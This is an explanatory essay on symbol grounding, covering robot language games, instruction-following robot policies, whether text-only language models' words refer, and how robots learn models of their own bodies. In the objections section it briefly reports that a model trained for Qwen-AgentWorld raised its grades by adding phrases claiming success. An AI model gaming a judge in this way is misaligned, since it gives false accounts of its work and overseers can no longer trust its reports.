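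Müller objects that the designers decided that being understood counts as success, and that the robots have no stake in it. He grants that the robots model part of how language functions, but says that "a model of lactation does not produce milk". He separates the easy problem of reproducing what meaning does in behaviour from the hard problem of explaining how physical processes give rise to meaning. The hard problem involves conscious experience, and robot experiments of this kind do not address it.

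The language games make progress on Müller's easy problem by showing that agents can form categories and agree on names for them without a designer's list of either. But besides supplying the goal, Steels and colleagues programmed in the script of the game and the willingness to cooperate, gave every agent the same senses and the same way of sorting what it sensed into categories, and let agents recognise each other's words perfectly. Agents struggled to agree on a vocabulary when their ways of describing a scene differed too much.

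The games also cover only the naming half of Harnad's proposal. An agent in the Talking Heads experiment might use "malewina" for something in the upper far left with little red in it, but no part of the word stands for "upper" or "left". These agents could not describe a zebra to each other by combining two words they already had. In *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Cangelosi says the step from naming things to relating symbols to each other needs the most research.

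### Symbols from skills

An agent can also derive symbols from what it can do. *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) starts with a robot that already has skills, such as opening a door. Each skill can start only in some states, and the robot can tell whether a skill is available in its present state. A symbol is a name for a set of states, with a test for whether the current state is in that set.

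Suppose a robot has two skills, opening a door and walking through it, and the state consists of the robot's distance from the door and the door's angle.

| Set of states | Distance from door | Door angle |
|---|---|---|
| Z₀: where the robot may be at the start | 0.6 to 0.8 m | 0° |
| I₁: where it can start opening the door | 0.5 to 1 m | Under 5° |
| Z₁: where it may be after opening the door | 0.7 to 0.9 m | 80° to 90° |
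| I₂: where it can start walking through | Under 2 m | Over 70° |

The plan "open the door, then walk through" is certain to be possible if

Z₀ ⊆ I₁ and Z₁ ⊆ I₂

where "⊆" means "lies entirely within". Both conditions hold here. If the hinge were stiff and the door might stop anywhere between 60° and 90°, part of Z₁ would lie outside I₂, and the robot could not rely on the plan. If every angle in that range were equally likely, it would work two times in three.

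Konidaris and colleagues prove that an agent can decide whether any plan is feasible if it can name the states where each skill can start and work out the states where it may end. The agent compares the states where one skill may end with those where the next can start, so each extra skill adds one comparison. The researchers also show that the agent needs both abilities, because any other correct test would have to be equivalent to these comparisons.

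In this example, "open" means "more than 70° open" because that is what this robot needs to get through. A wider robot would learn a different symbol. A programmer who wrote the rule by hand might have chosen 45°, and the robot's plans would have failed at the door. The symbols also form a small world model, since the robot can use them to predict which skills will be available after each action.

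The researchers first tried a version that handles probabilities in a computer game with ladders, doors and a locked treasure. The agent ran randomly chosen skills 4,000 times and derived 30 symbols and 345 rules from the results. One rule was that pushing a certain handle closes the door about 80 per cent of the time. With these rules, a standard planning program took less than a fifth of a second to work out how to fetch the treasure and return home, which takes at least 42 skills. Some rules were wrong in harmless ways. For example, they allowed the agent to climb down a ladder from places that were solid concrete.

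They then used a real robot with two arms, in a room with a cupboard, a cooler, a light switch and a bottle. Its programmers gave it ten skills, and people chose which ones it practised. An open cupboard door blocked the switch, and when the light inside the cupboard was on, it was too bright for the robot to find the bottle. Using data from 167 skill runs, the robot learned symbols directly from depth images, its position and its joint angles, and used them to plan. One symbol is true only when the cupboard door is open, which the robot needs to know before it reaches for the bottle.

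The method assumes that the robot can observe everything relevant. When the closed door hid the bottle, the researchers' software had to fill in the hidden region from the last image that showed it. The symbols also leave out anything that doesn't affect the skills, such as the bottle's colour. The agent gives its symbols names like "symbol29", so nobody can ask the robot in English whether the cupboard is open until someone connects those names to English words.

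### Learning what instructions mean

Instruction-following agents rely most on people because they start from human words. In 2017, Karl Moritz Hermann and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent in simulated 3D rooms. It received an image of what was in front of it and a written instruction such as "pick the red object", and it earned a reward for reaching the right object. Nobody told it which word referred to colour. After learning from these rewards and some extra training in prediction, it could follow some instructions that combined familiar words in new ways.

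SayCan, which Google researchers introduced in 2022, used a language model that already knew a lot about how words relate to each other. The robot had a list of skills with English descriptions. It scored each skill by multiplying two numbers:

score = (how well the description fits the instruction) × (chance that the skill works now)

The first number came from the language model and the second from the robot's own experience. Suppose someone asks for help with a spill. The language model gives "pick up the sponge" 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3. No sponge is in view, so picking one up has a 10 per cent chance of working, while searching has a 90 per cent chance. Multiplying the two numbers gives scores of 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot searches first. The second number connects the phrase to the robot's situation, but the designers had already chosen which phrase went with which skill.

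Vision-language-action models such as π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, both from 2025, do not use the list. A typical training objective measures only how far the network's movements are from those in the demonstrations it copies. This objective does not require the network to connect the word "mug" with mugs, and the network will use the word only if doing so helps it predict the movements.

This may be why π0.5 never lifted an object when asked to, even though it could pick objects up and place them elsewhere. Zholus and colleagues suspect that "lift" was rare in its training data. If so, the robot never learned to connect the word to an ability it evidently had.

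### Telling a grounded word from a shortcut

Suppose that whenever a mug stood on the left of the bench in the demonstrations, the instruction was to put it on the shelf. A policy could then ignore the words and succeed every time. To find out whether it does, a tester can change one thing and keep the rest the same:

| Change | If the words guide the policy | If it relies on a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
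| Replace the mug with a sponge | It does not treat the sponge as the mug | It puts the sponge on the shelf |
| Change the wall and the bench top | It still moves the mug | It may fail |
| Ask for the bowl beside the mug instead | It moves the bowl | It still moves the mug |
| After training on "mug on shelf" and "bowl in drawer", ask for "mug in drawer" | It combines the two | It repeats one of the trained tasks |
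| Remove the instruction | It can only guess between the possible tasks | It succeeds as before |

Removing the instruction is the easiest test to misread, because even a person might do the task without being told if the scene permits only one sensible task. Asking for a different task in the same scene is more informative because it shows whether the agent follows the instruction or does what it usually does there.

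Most of the published tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. *LangForce* (2026) notes that standard scores there already exceed 95 per cent, and that the test scenes are very similar to the training scenes. When *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changed the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings, models that had scored over 90 per cent fell to 0. This drop alone is weak evidence about whether the models understood the instructions, since moving an object can also defeat a policy that understands the request but has memorised its movements. It is more telling that the models still carried out the grasp after the researchers replaced the target with an unrelated object, and produced the same output when the instruction was garbled.

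*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested OpenVLA-OFT with blank instructions. The model's success rate barely changed on the Object suite, one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, and dropped significantly only on the Long suite, where the tasks have more steps.

Some models respond more to their instructions. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". It tested π0, the predecessor of π0.5, with and without RAS, the paper's method for stabilizing the influence of language.

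| LIBERO suite | π0 | π0 with RAS |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 29.2% | 79.0% |
| Object | 43.4% | 96.2% |
| Goal | 2.2% | 5.4% |
| Long | 30.2% | 69.4% |

The first column doesn't establish that π0 understands its usual instructions, because an unfamiliar sentence might simply disrupt the network. The second column supports this explanation, since π0 did much better on the same tasks without any useful words. On the Object suite, the policy must be able to get nearly everything it needs from the scene. But in the Goal suite, one scene serves ten goals, so a policy without a useful instruction can average at most 10 per cent.

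*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) uses this difference between suites. The study kept the starting scene fixed and gave OpenVLA-OFT the instruction for another task that was possible in that scene. It ran 21,350 episodes, including some with the instruction degraded in stages to gibberish and then removed. The policy followed the new instruction on the Goal suite, where only the words identify the task, but ignored it on the Spatial suite, where the layout predicts the task. OpenVLA-OFT can therefore act on words, but it learned to do so only where the demonstrations made them necessary.

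This is hard to reconcile with the blank-instruction result, in which success dropped significantly only on the Long suite. Without instructions, success on the Goal suite should have collapsed. One possibility is that small differences between starting scenes reveal the intended goal, and that the policy relies on them when it has no instruction.

The policy may follow a swapped instruction without understanding each word. With ten goals, it could treat each whole sentence as an arbitrary code for one goal. Only testing it on new combinations of known words can rule this out, and these swaps used instructions already in the benchmark. Hermann's agent did follow new combinations, but in a much simpler world.

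The obvious remedy is to collect demonstrations of several tasks in every scene, so that the network can't tell from the image alone which task to do. *LangForce* instead changes the training method to discourage the network from inferring the task from the image. *LangForce* measured how well a network could predict the instruction from the image alone, and treated worse predictions as a sign of success. But a network that had merely become worse at predicting words would also score well on this measure. Better evidence is that the method improved results on the Goal suite, where the instructions matter most, and made little difference on the other three suites.

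## Whether text alone can ground words

A robot policy can have a mug in view and fail to respond to the word "mug". A language model trained only on text has the opposite problem, because it has processed many sentences about mugs but never received a signal from one. This raises the questions of whether its word "mug" refers to mugs and whether it has learned what mugs are like, such as how they look and how a hand grips the handle.

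People can talk about things they have never perceived. Most people who talk about uranium, for example, have never been near any. Someone blind from birth can talk about red, and can know that it is more like orange than like green, without knowing how red looks.

### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) Their argument runs roughly as follows:

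1. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate.
3. A language model trained to predict text receives only form.
4. Form alone does not contain enough information to recover its relation to anything else.
5. Such a model therefore cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives.

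They support the fourth step with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

The octopus handles small talk well. Then A describes a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it repeats something B used to say, such as "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear chases A. A asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, and the octopus has no useful answer.

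The story combines a prediction that the octopus will eventually give itself away with a claim that its messages never meant anything. The prediction looks weaker now than when the story was written. When Bender and Koller sent the plea about the bear to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" A few years later, models often gave plausible answers to such requests. The claim about meaning does not depend on the prediction. Even if A never noticed the switch, many people would still say that the octopus didn't know what a coconut was.

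The third step no longer describes most of the models people use. Bender and Koller accept that a system might learn some meaning from data that goes beyond form, such as Java code with tests that list inputs and expected outputs, if the learner can interpret the tests. Developers now train chatbots on people's judgements of their answers, and they train some models, such as Meta's Code World Model, on records of what programs did when they ran. The original argument applies only to the stage of training before that.

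Bender and Koller also cite research showing that Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and that infants learned Mandarin sound distinctions from a live speaker but not from recordings. These findings are good evidence about how children learn, but weaker evidence about a network that receives vastly more words of text than any child hears.

### Colours, directions and the shape of the world

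One reply to the octopus argument is that text carries traces of the world that produced it. People write about red and orange in similar contexts partly because the colours look similar, and they usually recount events in the order they happened. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) reviews several studies from 2021 to 2023 that looked for such traces in language models.

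Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared models' internal representations of colour words with CIELAB, a colour space in which distances reflect how different two colours look to people. They found that the representations and the colour space had a similar structure.

In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether a model could use this kind of structure. They gave GPT-3 examples of colour words with their RGB codes, which specify a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue, then asked it for the codes of other colour words. GPT-3 did well, but it may have memorised some of the answers, because web pages often list colour names beside their codes.

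Their results on directions are harder to explain as memorization. They drew small grids out of text characters, where the position of one special character stood for a direction such as "left" or "northeast". Given examples of only some directions, GPT-3 could name others, even when the researchers rotated the grid so that associations from ordinary text, such as north with up, would have given wrong answers. Smaller models failed the test.

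In 2023, Jiaang Li and colleagues found that a linear formula could translate between the representations of language models trained only on text and those of vision models trained only on images. Across 12 language models and 14 vision models, the larger models matched better. Jack Merullo and colleagues fed a vision model's output into a language model through a similar formula, and the language model could often describe the picture accurately.

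So text can teach a network a lot about how things in the world relate, but those relations don't determine which things the words refer to. Suppose a model has learned only which of the four compass words are neighbours and which are opposites. Eight placements of the words on a real compass fit these relations: four rotations and the mirror image of each. An example showing that north is up leaves two possibilities, and a second showing that east is right leaves one. In Patel and Pavlick's experiment, the model had learned the relations from text, and the researchers' examples connected them to the grid.

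A whole language has far fewer symmetries than a compass, so fewer ways of matching its words to things would fit. But Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that mappings between two sets of things are easy to find, and most don't make one set about the other. They allow a possible exception for words like "and" and "but", whose meaning may consist entirely in their relations to other words, whereas a word like "coconut" needs more than those relations.

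### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière, who are both philosophers, call this the vector grounding problem, because language models work with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols. They separate five things that researchers call grounding:

| Kind | What it connects, in the case of "mug" |
|---|---|
| Referential | The word or internal state with actual mugs |
| Sensorimotor | The word with stored sights of mugs and movements for gripping them |
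| Relational | The word with other words, such as "cup" and "handle" |
| Communicative | One speaker's use of the word with another's, so that both mean the same thing |
| Epistemic | The word with stored information, such as an entry in a shop's catalogue |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. The other kinds connect one representation with another, which leaves unexplained how the second representation came to be about anything. They make the same objection to Harnad's proposal, which connects words to stored sensory signals. Cojocariu (2026) thinks the problem remains unsolved, but agrees in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* that the referential kind is the relevant one.

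Coelho Mollo and Millière separate it from sensorimotor grounding by imagining an implant that records everything millions of people ever see, hear, feel and do. A network learns from these recordings to predict the next few seconds of a person's experience. It would connect the word "mug" with every sensation of holding one. Yet like a language model, it would have learned only from records of other people's interactions with the world. The recordings would contain much more information than text does, but Coelho Mollo and Millière see that as a difference of degree.

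### Causes and training history

Some theories hold that a state is about something only if it has a causal link to that thing and a suitable history. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but smoke doesn't represent fire unless some system uses it to find out about fire. A causal link alone isn't enough, because a state that represented whatever caused it could never be wrong.

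A state can misrepresent because its selection history gives it a function. For example, evolution preserved some neurons in the visual cortex because they respond to edges. If one of them responds when there is no edge, it fails to perform its function and misrepresents the scene. Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, requires that selection favoured the state because the information it carries helped the system persist or reproduce.

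They argue that language models can have the causal link through the people who wrote the text. Most people's thoughts about uranium depend on a similar chain of testimony but are still about uranium.

The history is harder to supply. A model that only predicts text succeeds if it predicts the right word, whether or not the sentence is true. For example, Rome is further north than New York, but many people think the opposite. If most of the training text contains this mistake, the model should repeat it.

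Fine-tuning with human feedback can change that. People rank several answers to the same question, partly by whether they are true, and another model learns to predict these rankings. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers that would rank highly. If the raters check a map, this training will preserve an internal state that puts Rome further north because that state matches the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that such a state has the function of tracking the facts and can therefore be about those facts.

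They argue more tentatively that prediction alone may sometimes be enough, especially in a closed world like Othello, where tracking the discs helps a network predict legal moves.

### Objections to the account

The chain of testimony may be too indirect to ground a model's words. Nunes and Antunes (2024) say in *Machines of Meaning* that most accounts of grounding require causal connections through which an agent interacts with its environment without an outside observer in between. A person who has only heard of uranium has still handled other metals and felt their weight, and can use that experience to understand the testimony. A model trained only on text has no such experience. Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that this complete dependence on other people is a substantial difference. It seems to affect how much the model knows about what uranium is like more than whether its word refers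 to uranium.

The step from human ratings to truth is more vulnerable. If the raters also believe that New York is further north, training will favour the wrong answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that a state can have a job even if it does it badly, just as prey animals often react to predators that aren't there. But this assumes that the job is to match the world and not to please the raters. Qwen-AgentWorld's training shows that a model can please a judge without matching the world, since the model learned to raise its grades by adding phrases claiming success. The problem is smaller when the reward depends on something like whether a program runs, which doesn't depend on what a judge believes.

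Readers of the 2026 post also worried that the conditions are too easy to meet. Wolfgang Stegemann commented that a thermometer's reading also depends on the temperature, though the thermometer understands nothing. Wojciech Kryszak added that engineers also tune the internal states of simple feedback controllers for successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept both points, because they do not claim that grounded states amount to understanding, a mind or consciousness. For example, some neurons respond to edges without understanding them.

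That reply leads to the question in *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023): what does referential grounding achieve if it is not evidence of understanding? One answer is that it makes a model's statements true or false whether or not anyone interprets them. If the account is correct, this achievement is real but much smaller than what most people have in mind when they ask whether a chatbot knows what it is talking about.

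It is also unclear what the states would be about. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models may divide the world in ways that do not match human concepts. A state that researchers label "mug" might track some other category that is useful for prediction.

### How models rate 4,442 words

Even if a model's words refer to things, the model may contain little information about what those things are like. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* by comparing how people and models rate words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 raters.

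Seven of the ratings measured qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete the thing is. Another six measured how much people experience it through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body. The last five measured how much they experience it through actions of the legs, arms, mouth, head and torso. The sensory and motor ratings covered 4,442 words, and the other seven covered 5,553.

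The models received almost the same instructions as the people. But when asked how much they experienced something, the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much human beings experience it. The study therefore measures what models know about human reports of experience, and even a perfect score would not show that a model experiences anything.

The models agreed well with people on most of the non-sensory ratings. GPT-4's rank correlation with the average human rating was 0.93 for pleasantness, where 1 means the same order, compared with 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm actions. Xu and colleagues also checked whether a model agreed with an individual person as well as two people agreed with each other. This table shows the number of ratings on which they found no significant shortfall:

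| Model | Non-sensory (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, text only | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4, text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM, text only | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini, text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The sensory comparisons used only 105 pairs of people and the motor comparisons only 196, against 22,730 for the non-sensory ones. Small samples make a shortfall harder to detect, so the table may make GPT-4 look better on the senses and movement than it is.

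Another analysis compared models with people on the overall pattern of similarities between words, such as whether their ratings place pasta closer to noodles than to roses. The OpenAI models agreed with people only slightly less on sensory than on non-sensory ratings, but much less on motor ratings. The Google models agreed poorly with people on both sensory and motor ratings, with no significant difference between the two. The evidence that movement is harder to learn from text than sensation is therefore mixed.

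Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak motor results. People may seldom describe their movements in writing, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. If the first is right, more text about movement should improve the results. The study can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The models date from 2023, so current ones may do better, though Xu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, a later model, performed about as well as GPT-4.

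### What images add

If images help a model learn what things are like, GPT-4 and Gemini should improve on their text-only counterparts mostly in ratings connected with sight. Xu and colleagues measured this connection by correlating people's ratings on each question with their ratings for vision. The correlation is 0.62 for concreteness and 0.01 for taste.

From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, agreement with people on concreteness rose from 0.71 to 0.93, while agreement on how exciting things are stayed at 0.64. Across all 18 ratings, how closely a rating was connected with sight accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement between the two OpenAI models, and 26 per cent between the two Google models.

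This fits the idea that images help, but the models in each pair may also differ in size, text and later training, and their developers have published few details. GPT-4 also came much closer than GPT-3.5 to people's taste ratings. In the comparison with individual raters, it fell short by 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 2.79 for GPT-3.5. Images can hardly explain that improvement, because taste ratings have little to do with sight. DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, matched GPT-4. Better training on text probably accounts for part of what looks like an effect of images.

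To isolate the effect, researchers would have to train the same network on the same text with and without pictures. They would also need to test more than ratings, since a model could rate "tomato" as highly visual without using that information elsewhere. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* describes four experiments that go beyond ratings and test whether models trained on text and images respond to details that a sentence implies but doesn't state, as people seem to. The models were sensitive to some of these details, including colour.

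Even if text could eventually supply most of what images add, images may supply it sooner. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3's training text would take a person 20,000 years to read.

### What tools and feedback add

Lu and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison for feedback from actions. When they shuffled the results between actions, their agent lost most of what it had gained from learning to predict the results. Model size and the amount of text stayed the same, so the lost part of the gain came from the correct pairing of actions and results. The actions and results were all text, which suggests that an agent can benefit from interaction without a camera or a body.

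Tools give the command-line program the same kind of feedback, because an error message about a missing log file depends on what is on the disk, not on what people tend to write about log files.

By contrast, giving a language model a body may do nothing to help its words refer to things. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of SayCan, a robot whose successes and failures never changed its language model. They also exclude CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions, because they see no way its training could give it a standard of truth. That seems too strict, since whether a caption fits a picture also depends on something outside language, and it's hard to see why a rater's verdict should count for more.

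They are more optimistic about an agent that Felix Hill and colleagues trained in 2020. It explored a simulated room, and when it looked at an unfamiliar object, it received a sentence such as "This is a dax." It then had to obey instructions like "pick up a dax" and earned a reward for choosing correctly, so whether it used the word successfully depended on which object it picked up.

In their 2026 post, they extend this reasoning to recent vision-language-action models, including the family that π0.5 belongs to. They say training preserves some of these models' internal states because those states help the robot achieve certain results. But a policy that only copies demonstrations isn't rewarded for getting the mug onto the shelf, and it may learn to ignore the words. A policy trained on the success of its own actions would fit their argument better.

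### Which findings bear on reference

Suppose a company has two identical backup machines, and the command-line program works on one of them. Everything the program has learned about "the backup machine" fits both equally well. The phrase still refers to the machine that runs its commands and returns its errors, because the program is connected to that one.

The colour and direction studies, the comparisons of text and image models, and Xu and colleagues' ratings all measure similarity of structure, that is, whether a model arranges words as perception does or rates them as people do. A perfect match would not establish reference, as the two machines show, and a poor match would not rule it out, because people can refer to uranium while being wrong about most of its properties.

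Evidence about reference has to come from how a model acquired its internal states and what those states do. The Othello edits are relevant because they show a state that tracks the board and guides the choice of moves. Hill's experiment and the details of how developers reward a chatbot for true answers are also relevant. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, there is a reasonable case that a model trained only to predict text refers to the squares of a board it has learned to track. The case that it refers to mugs is weaker, but becomes stronger if training has corrected the model against the facts. Even a model that refers to mugs could have little information about how it feels to lift one, and the ratings are better evidence about that.

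## How robots learn a model of their own body

To reach for a mug, a robot arm's controller must work out which joint angles will bring the gripper to it. Robots normally do this with a body model that engineers supply. *Body models in humans, animals, and robots* (Hoffmann, 2020) explains that such a model usually describes each link of an arm with four numbers, two lengths and two angles. Combining these with the joint readings gives the gripper's position, a calculation called forward kinematics. Inverse kinematics calculates the joint angles needed to reach a desired position.

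For an arm that moves in a flat plane, with links of length L₁ and L₂ and joint angles θ₁ and θ₂, forward kinematics takes two lines:

x = L₁ cos θ₁ + L₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = L₁ sin θ₁ + L₂ sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

Suppose the links are 40 and 30 centimetres long and the arm is fully stretched. If the shoulder sensor is wrong by one degree, the gripper will be 1.2 centimetres from its predicted position, which is enough to miss a mug's handle.

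The maker's drawing can't prevent this, because it describes the robot as designed. Gears wear, collisions bend links, and owners attach longer grippers. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, point out that an accurate drawing may not exist for a robot after damage or repair. A robot that learns a self-model from its own movements can update it. The usual procedure has five steps:

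1. Move the joints through many poses, often at random.
2. Record the joint readings and camera images in each pose.
3. Fit a model that predicts the body's shape or position from the joint readings.
4. Test the model on poses that played no part in the fitting.
5. Keep comparing predictions with new observations, and refit the model if the errors grow.

These robots start with more information than Pierce and Kuipers's program, which had to work out the layout of its sensors. Their joint readings and images already arrive in separate channels.

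### Separating the body from the scene

A robot's camera records its body along with the bench, the mug and anyone walking past. One way to find the body in the image is to look for whatever moves when the robot sends a command. *Robot in the mirror* (2020) credits Fitzpatrick and Metta with an early version of this method, which compared motion in the image with the motor signal.

Suppose a robot commands its arm to move or rest at random, half the time each. The part of the image that shows the arm matches the command 90 per cent of the time, changing when the arm should move and staying still when it should rest. Anything else matches only half the time. Ten matches in a row are then (0.9 / 0.5)¹⁰, or about 357, times as likely for the arm as for something else. A fan that never stops would soon fail to match, because it also moves while the arm rests.

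The image changes slightly after the command, so the robot has to allow for the delay. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) describes a robot that learned this delay and used it to recognise its own motion. The paper also notes that two robots of the same make would have nearly the same delay. If both received the same commands, neither could tell its own motion from the other's by timing alone.

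More detailed predictions help a robot distinguish its body from other objects. In *Robot self/other distinction* (2020), a robot learns to predict where its hand should appear and how the image should change when it moves. It then uses its prediction errors to judge whether it caused what it sees. But a mug in its gripper also moves with its commands, so the robot could mistake the mug for part of its body while holding it.

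A mirror is a harder case, because the reflection really does follow the commands. The test is right if the aim is to recognise the robot in the mirror, but when used to map the body, it adds a second arm behind the glass. Requiring body parts to be connected might prevent this. Nguyen, Georgie and colleagues (2020), in *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots*, mention a similar limit in people, whose sense of their body's shape cannot extend to a mouse pointer, even though the pointer moves with the hand.

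Passing a mirror test is weak evidence of self-awareness. *Robot in the mirror* concludes that researchers largely engineered self-recognition into most of the robots it reviews.

Mirrors also disrupt robots that have no need to recognise themselves. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five robot policies on eight simulated tasks, with and without mirrors. Without mirrors, the policies succeeded 61 to 73 per cent of the time. With mirrors, the average drop in success across three mirror arrangements ranged from 10.8 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra to 56.7 for Rex-M1 Preview. Some robots reached for the reflections of objects.

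A mirror is also an obstacle, so Liu and colleagues repeated some trials with plain panels of the same shape. In 25 of 120 matched trials, the policy WALL-OSS failed with two mirrors but succeeded with two panels, and in two trials the reverse happened. WALL-OSS succeeded in 67.5 per cent of trials with neither mirrors nor panels and 15 per cent with two mirrors, and the failure counts imply about 34 per cent with two panels. The reflections therefore caused some failures, but the obstacles seem to have caused more. The experiment tested how policies handle objects, not whether they can model their own bodies, but a self-model that learns from images would face the same reflections.

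### Choosing the most informative movement

Random movements can waste time or cause harm. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that chose its movements to learn its shape quickly. Bongard explained in *Scientific American* that a damaged planetary rover that practised hundreds of thousands of movements might damage itself further or fall off a cliff.

The robot had eight motorised joints and two sensors that measured the tilt of its main body. After a first random action, its program generated 15 candidate body models that fitted the tilt readings. It then searched for the action for which the candidates' predictions differed most, had the robot carry it out and revised the models. Exploring agents use disagreement between predictions in the same way to find gaps in their world models.

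Suppose two candidate models differ only in the length of the right leg. If the robot lifts that leg, both predict no tilt. If it pushes down with that leg, one predicts a tilt of 12 degrees and the other 4. Pushing down therefore helps the robot choose between them.

The researchers compared this method with two that used random actions. All three used 16 physical actions per run and about the same amount of computation.

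| | All random actions first, then modelling | Random actions alternating with modelling | Actions chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the correct arrangement of parts | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Average model error | 9.6 cm | 9.7 cm | 7.3 cm |
| Average error in the damaged leg's length | 5.6 cm | 4.6 cm | 2.2 cm |

The last row comes from a second experiment, in which the lower part of one leg was missing. The robot started from its best earlier model and could change only the limb sizes in that model. It inferred that the leg was shorter, then used the revised model to find a new way of walking forward.

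With 30 runs per method, the differences in the first row could be due to chance, but the differences in average error are too large for that. Even the best method got the arrangement of parts wrong in most runs. The robot had no direct way to detect this, though runs whose final models differed more from one another tended to have larger errors (a rank correlation of 0.43).

### Asking whether the body occupies a point

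A model that predicts only where the gripper will be can't warn that the elbow will hit a shelf. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a network to answer questions about the whole body. It takes a point in space and a set of joint angles, and estimates how far that point is from the robot's surface:

d = f(x, y, z, θ₁, θ₂, θ₃, θ₄)

If d is zero, the robot's surface passes through that point. To check a pose for collisions, a planner computes d at many points on an obstacle's surface.

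The network learned from random movements of a four-joint arm surrounded by five depth cameras, which measure distance as well as colour. The physical experiment provided 7,888 poses, each taking about eight seconds. The model's predictions were accurate to about 1 per cent of the workspace.

In a simulated planning test, the arm had to touch a ball without hitting a block. Out of 100 tasks, the planner found 95 paths that the model predicted would avoid collisions, and 92 of them did.

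The researchers then changed the real arm. In one test, they disconnected the data cable of one motor, so its joint stayed at 90 degrees. In another, they attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm. The prediction error rose sharply in both cases.

To identify what had changed, the program searched for the joint angles that best fit the arm's new appearance. With the cable disconnected, the inferred angle for that joint was always near 90 degrees, whatever the command. With the stick attached, the inferred angles matched the commands, so the program attributed the difference to a change in the arm's shape. About 50 new observations and eight minutes of further training were enough to update the model. However, the program checked for only these two kinds of change, and the researchers did not test both at once.

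### Learning from ordinary video

In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) used a single ordinary camera instead of five calibrated depth cameras, which are awkward to install. They recorded 12,000 small images of a four-joint arm and kept 2,000 for testing.

A single image doesn't show depth, but as the arm turns, the camera records it from different sides. The network estimates which points in space the arm fills in each pose. From these estimates, it predicts the arm's outline in the image, compares this with the real outline, and corrects the estimates. The researchers used the model to guide a real arm along a spiral and around obstacles. When they replaced one link with a bent one, the predictions no longer matched the images, and further training on new images reduced the error.

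Hu and colleagues got the outlines by using colour to separate the arm from the background. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra, 2025) tested this step in front of leaves, pigeons and a cluttered laboratory. It divided the area shared by the predicted and true outlines by the total area the two cover together. For example, two regions of 100 pixels each that share 80 score 80/120, or 0.67.

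Picking out the robot by colour scored only 0.15 to 0.25, while a network trained to recognise the robot's pixels scored 0.67 to 0.71. These scores measure the accuracy of the outlines, not of the body models that a robot would learn from them. In separate tests, blur and other image noise made errors in the body model three to five times larger, and filters suited to each kind of noise removed most of the increase.

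The network that produced the better outlines learned from images in which the robot's pixels were already marked. So in both studies, the designers helped separate the robot from the scene before it began to model its body. Robots might need less of this help if they identified their bodies by how those bodies respond to commands.

### When a good picture hides a bad model

Matching images is not enough for accurate movement. *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (Chen and Tan, 2026) keeps the robot's appearance separate from the geometry of its joints. The model has three learned parts: a cloud of small coloured blobs that reproduces the robot's appearance in one pose, a label assigning each blob to a rigid link, and an axis for each joint.

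The blobs come from photographs taken from many angles. To assign each blob to a link, the robot moves one joint at a time, which moves only the links beyond that joint.

The axes come from a separate measurement. When only one joint moves, a marker on the end of the arm travels along a circle centred on that joint's axis. In two dimensions, for example, if an anticlockwise quarter turn takes the marker from (30, 0) to (10, 20), the joint must be at (10, 0), 20 units from both positions. This calculation doesn't require the shape of the arm between the joint and the marker.

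To predict a new pose, the model applies the joints' movements in order, from the base to the link in question:

T(q) = exp(ξ₁q₁) exp(ξ₂q₂) … exp(ξₙqₙ)

Here q₁ is the reading of the first joint, ξ₁ describes its axis, and each exponential is the resulting rotation or slide. T moves every blob on the link to its new place.

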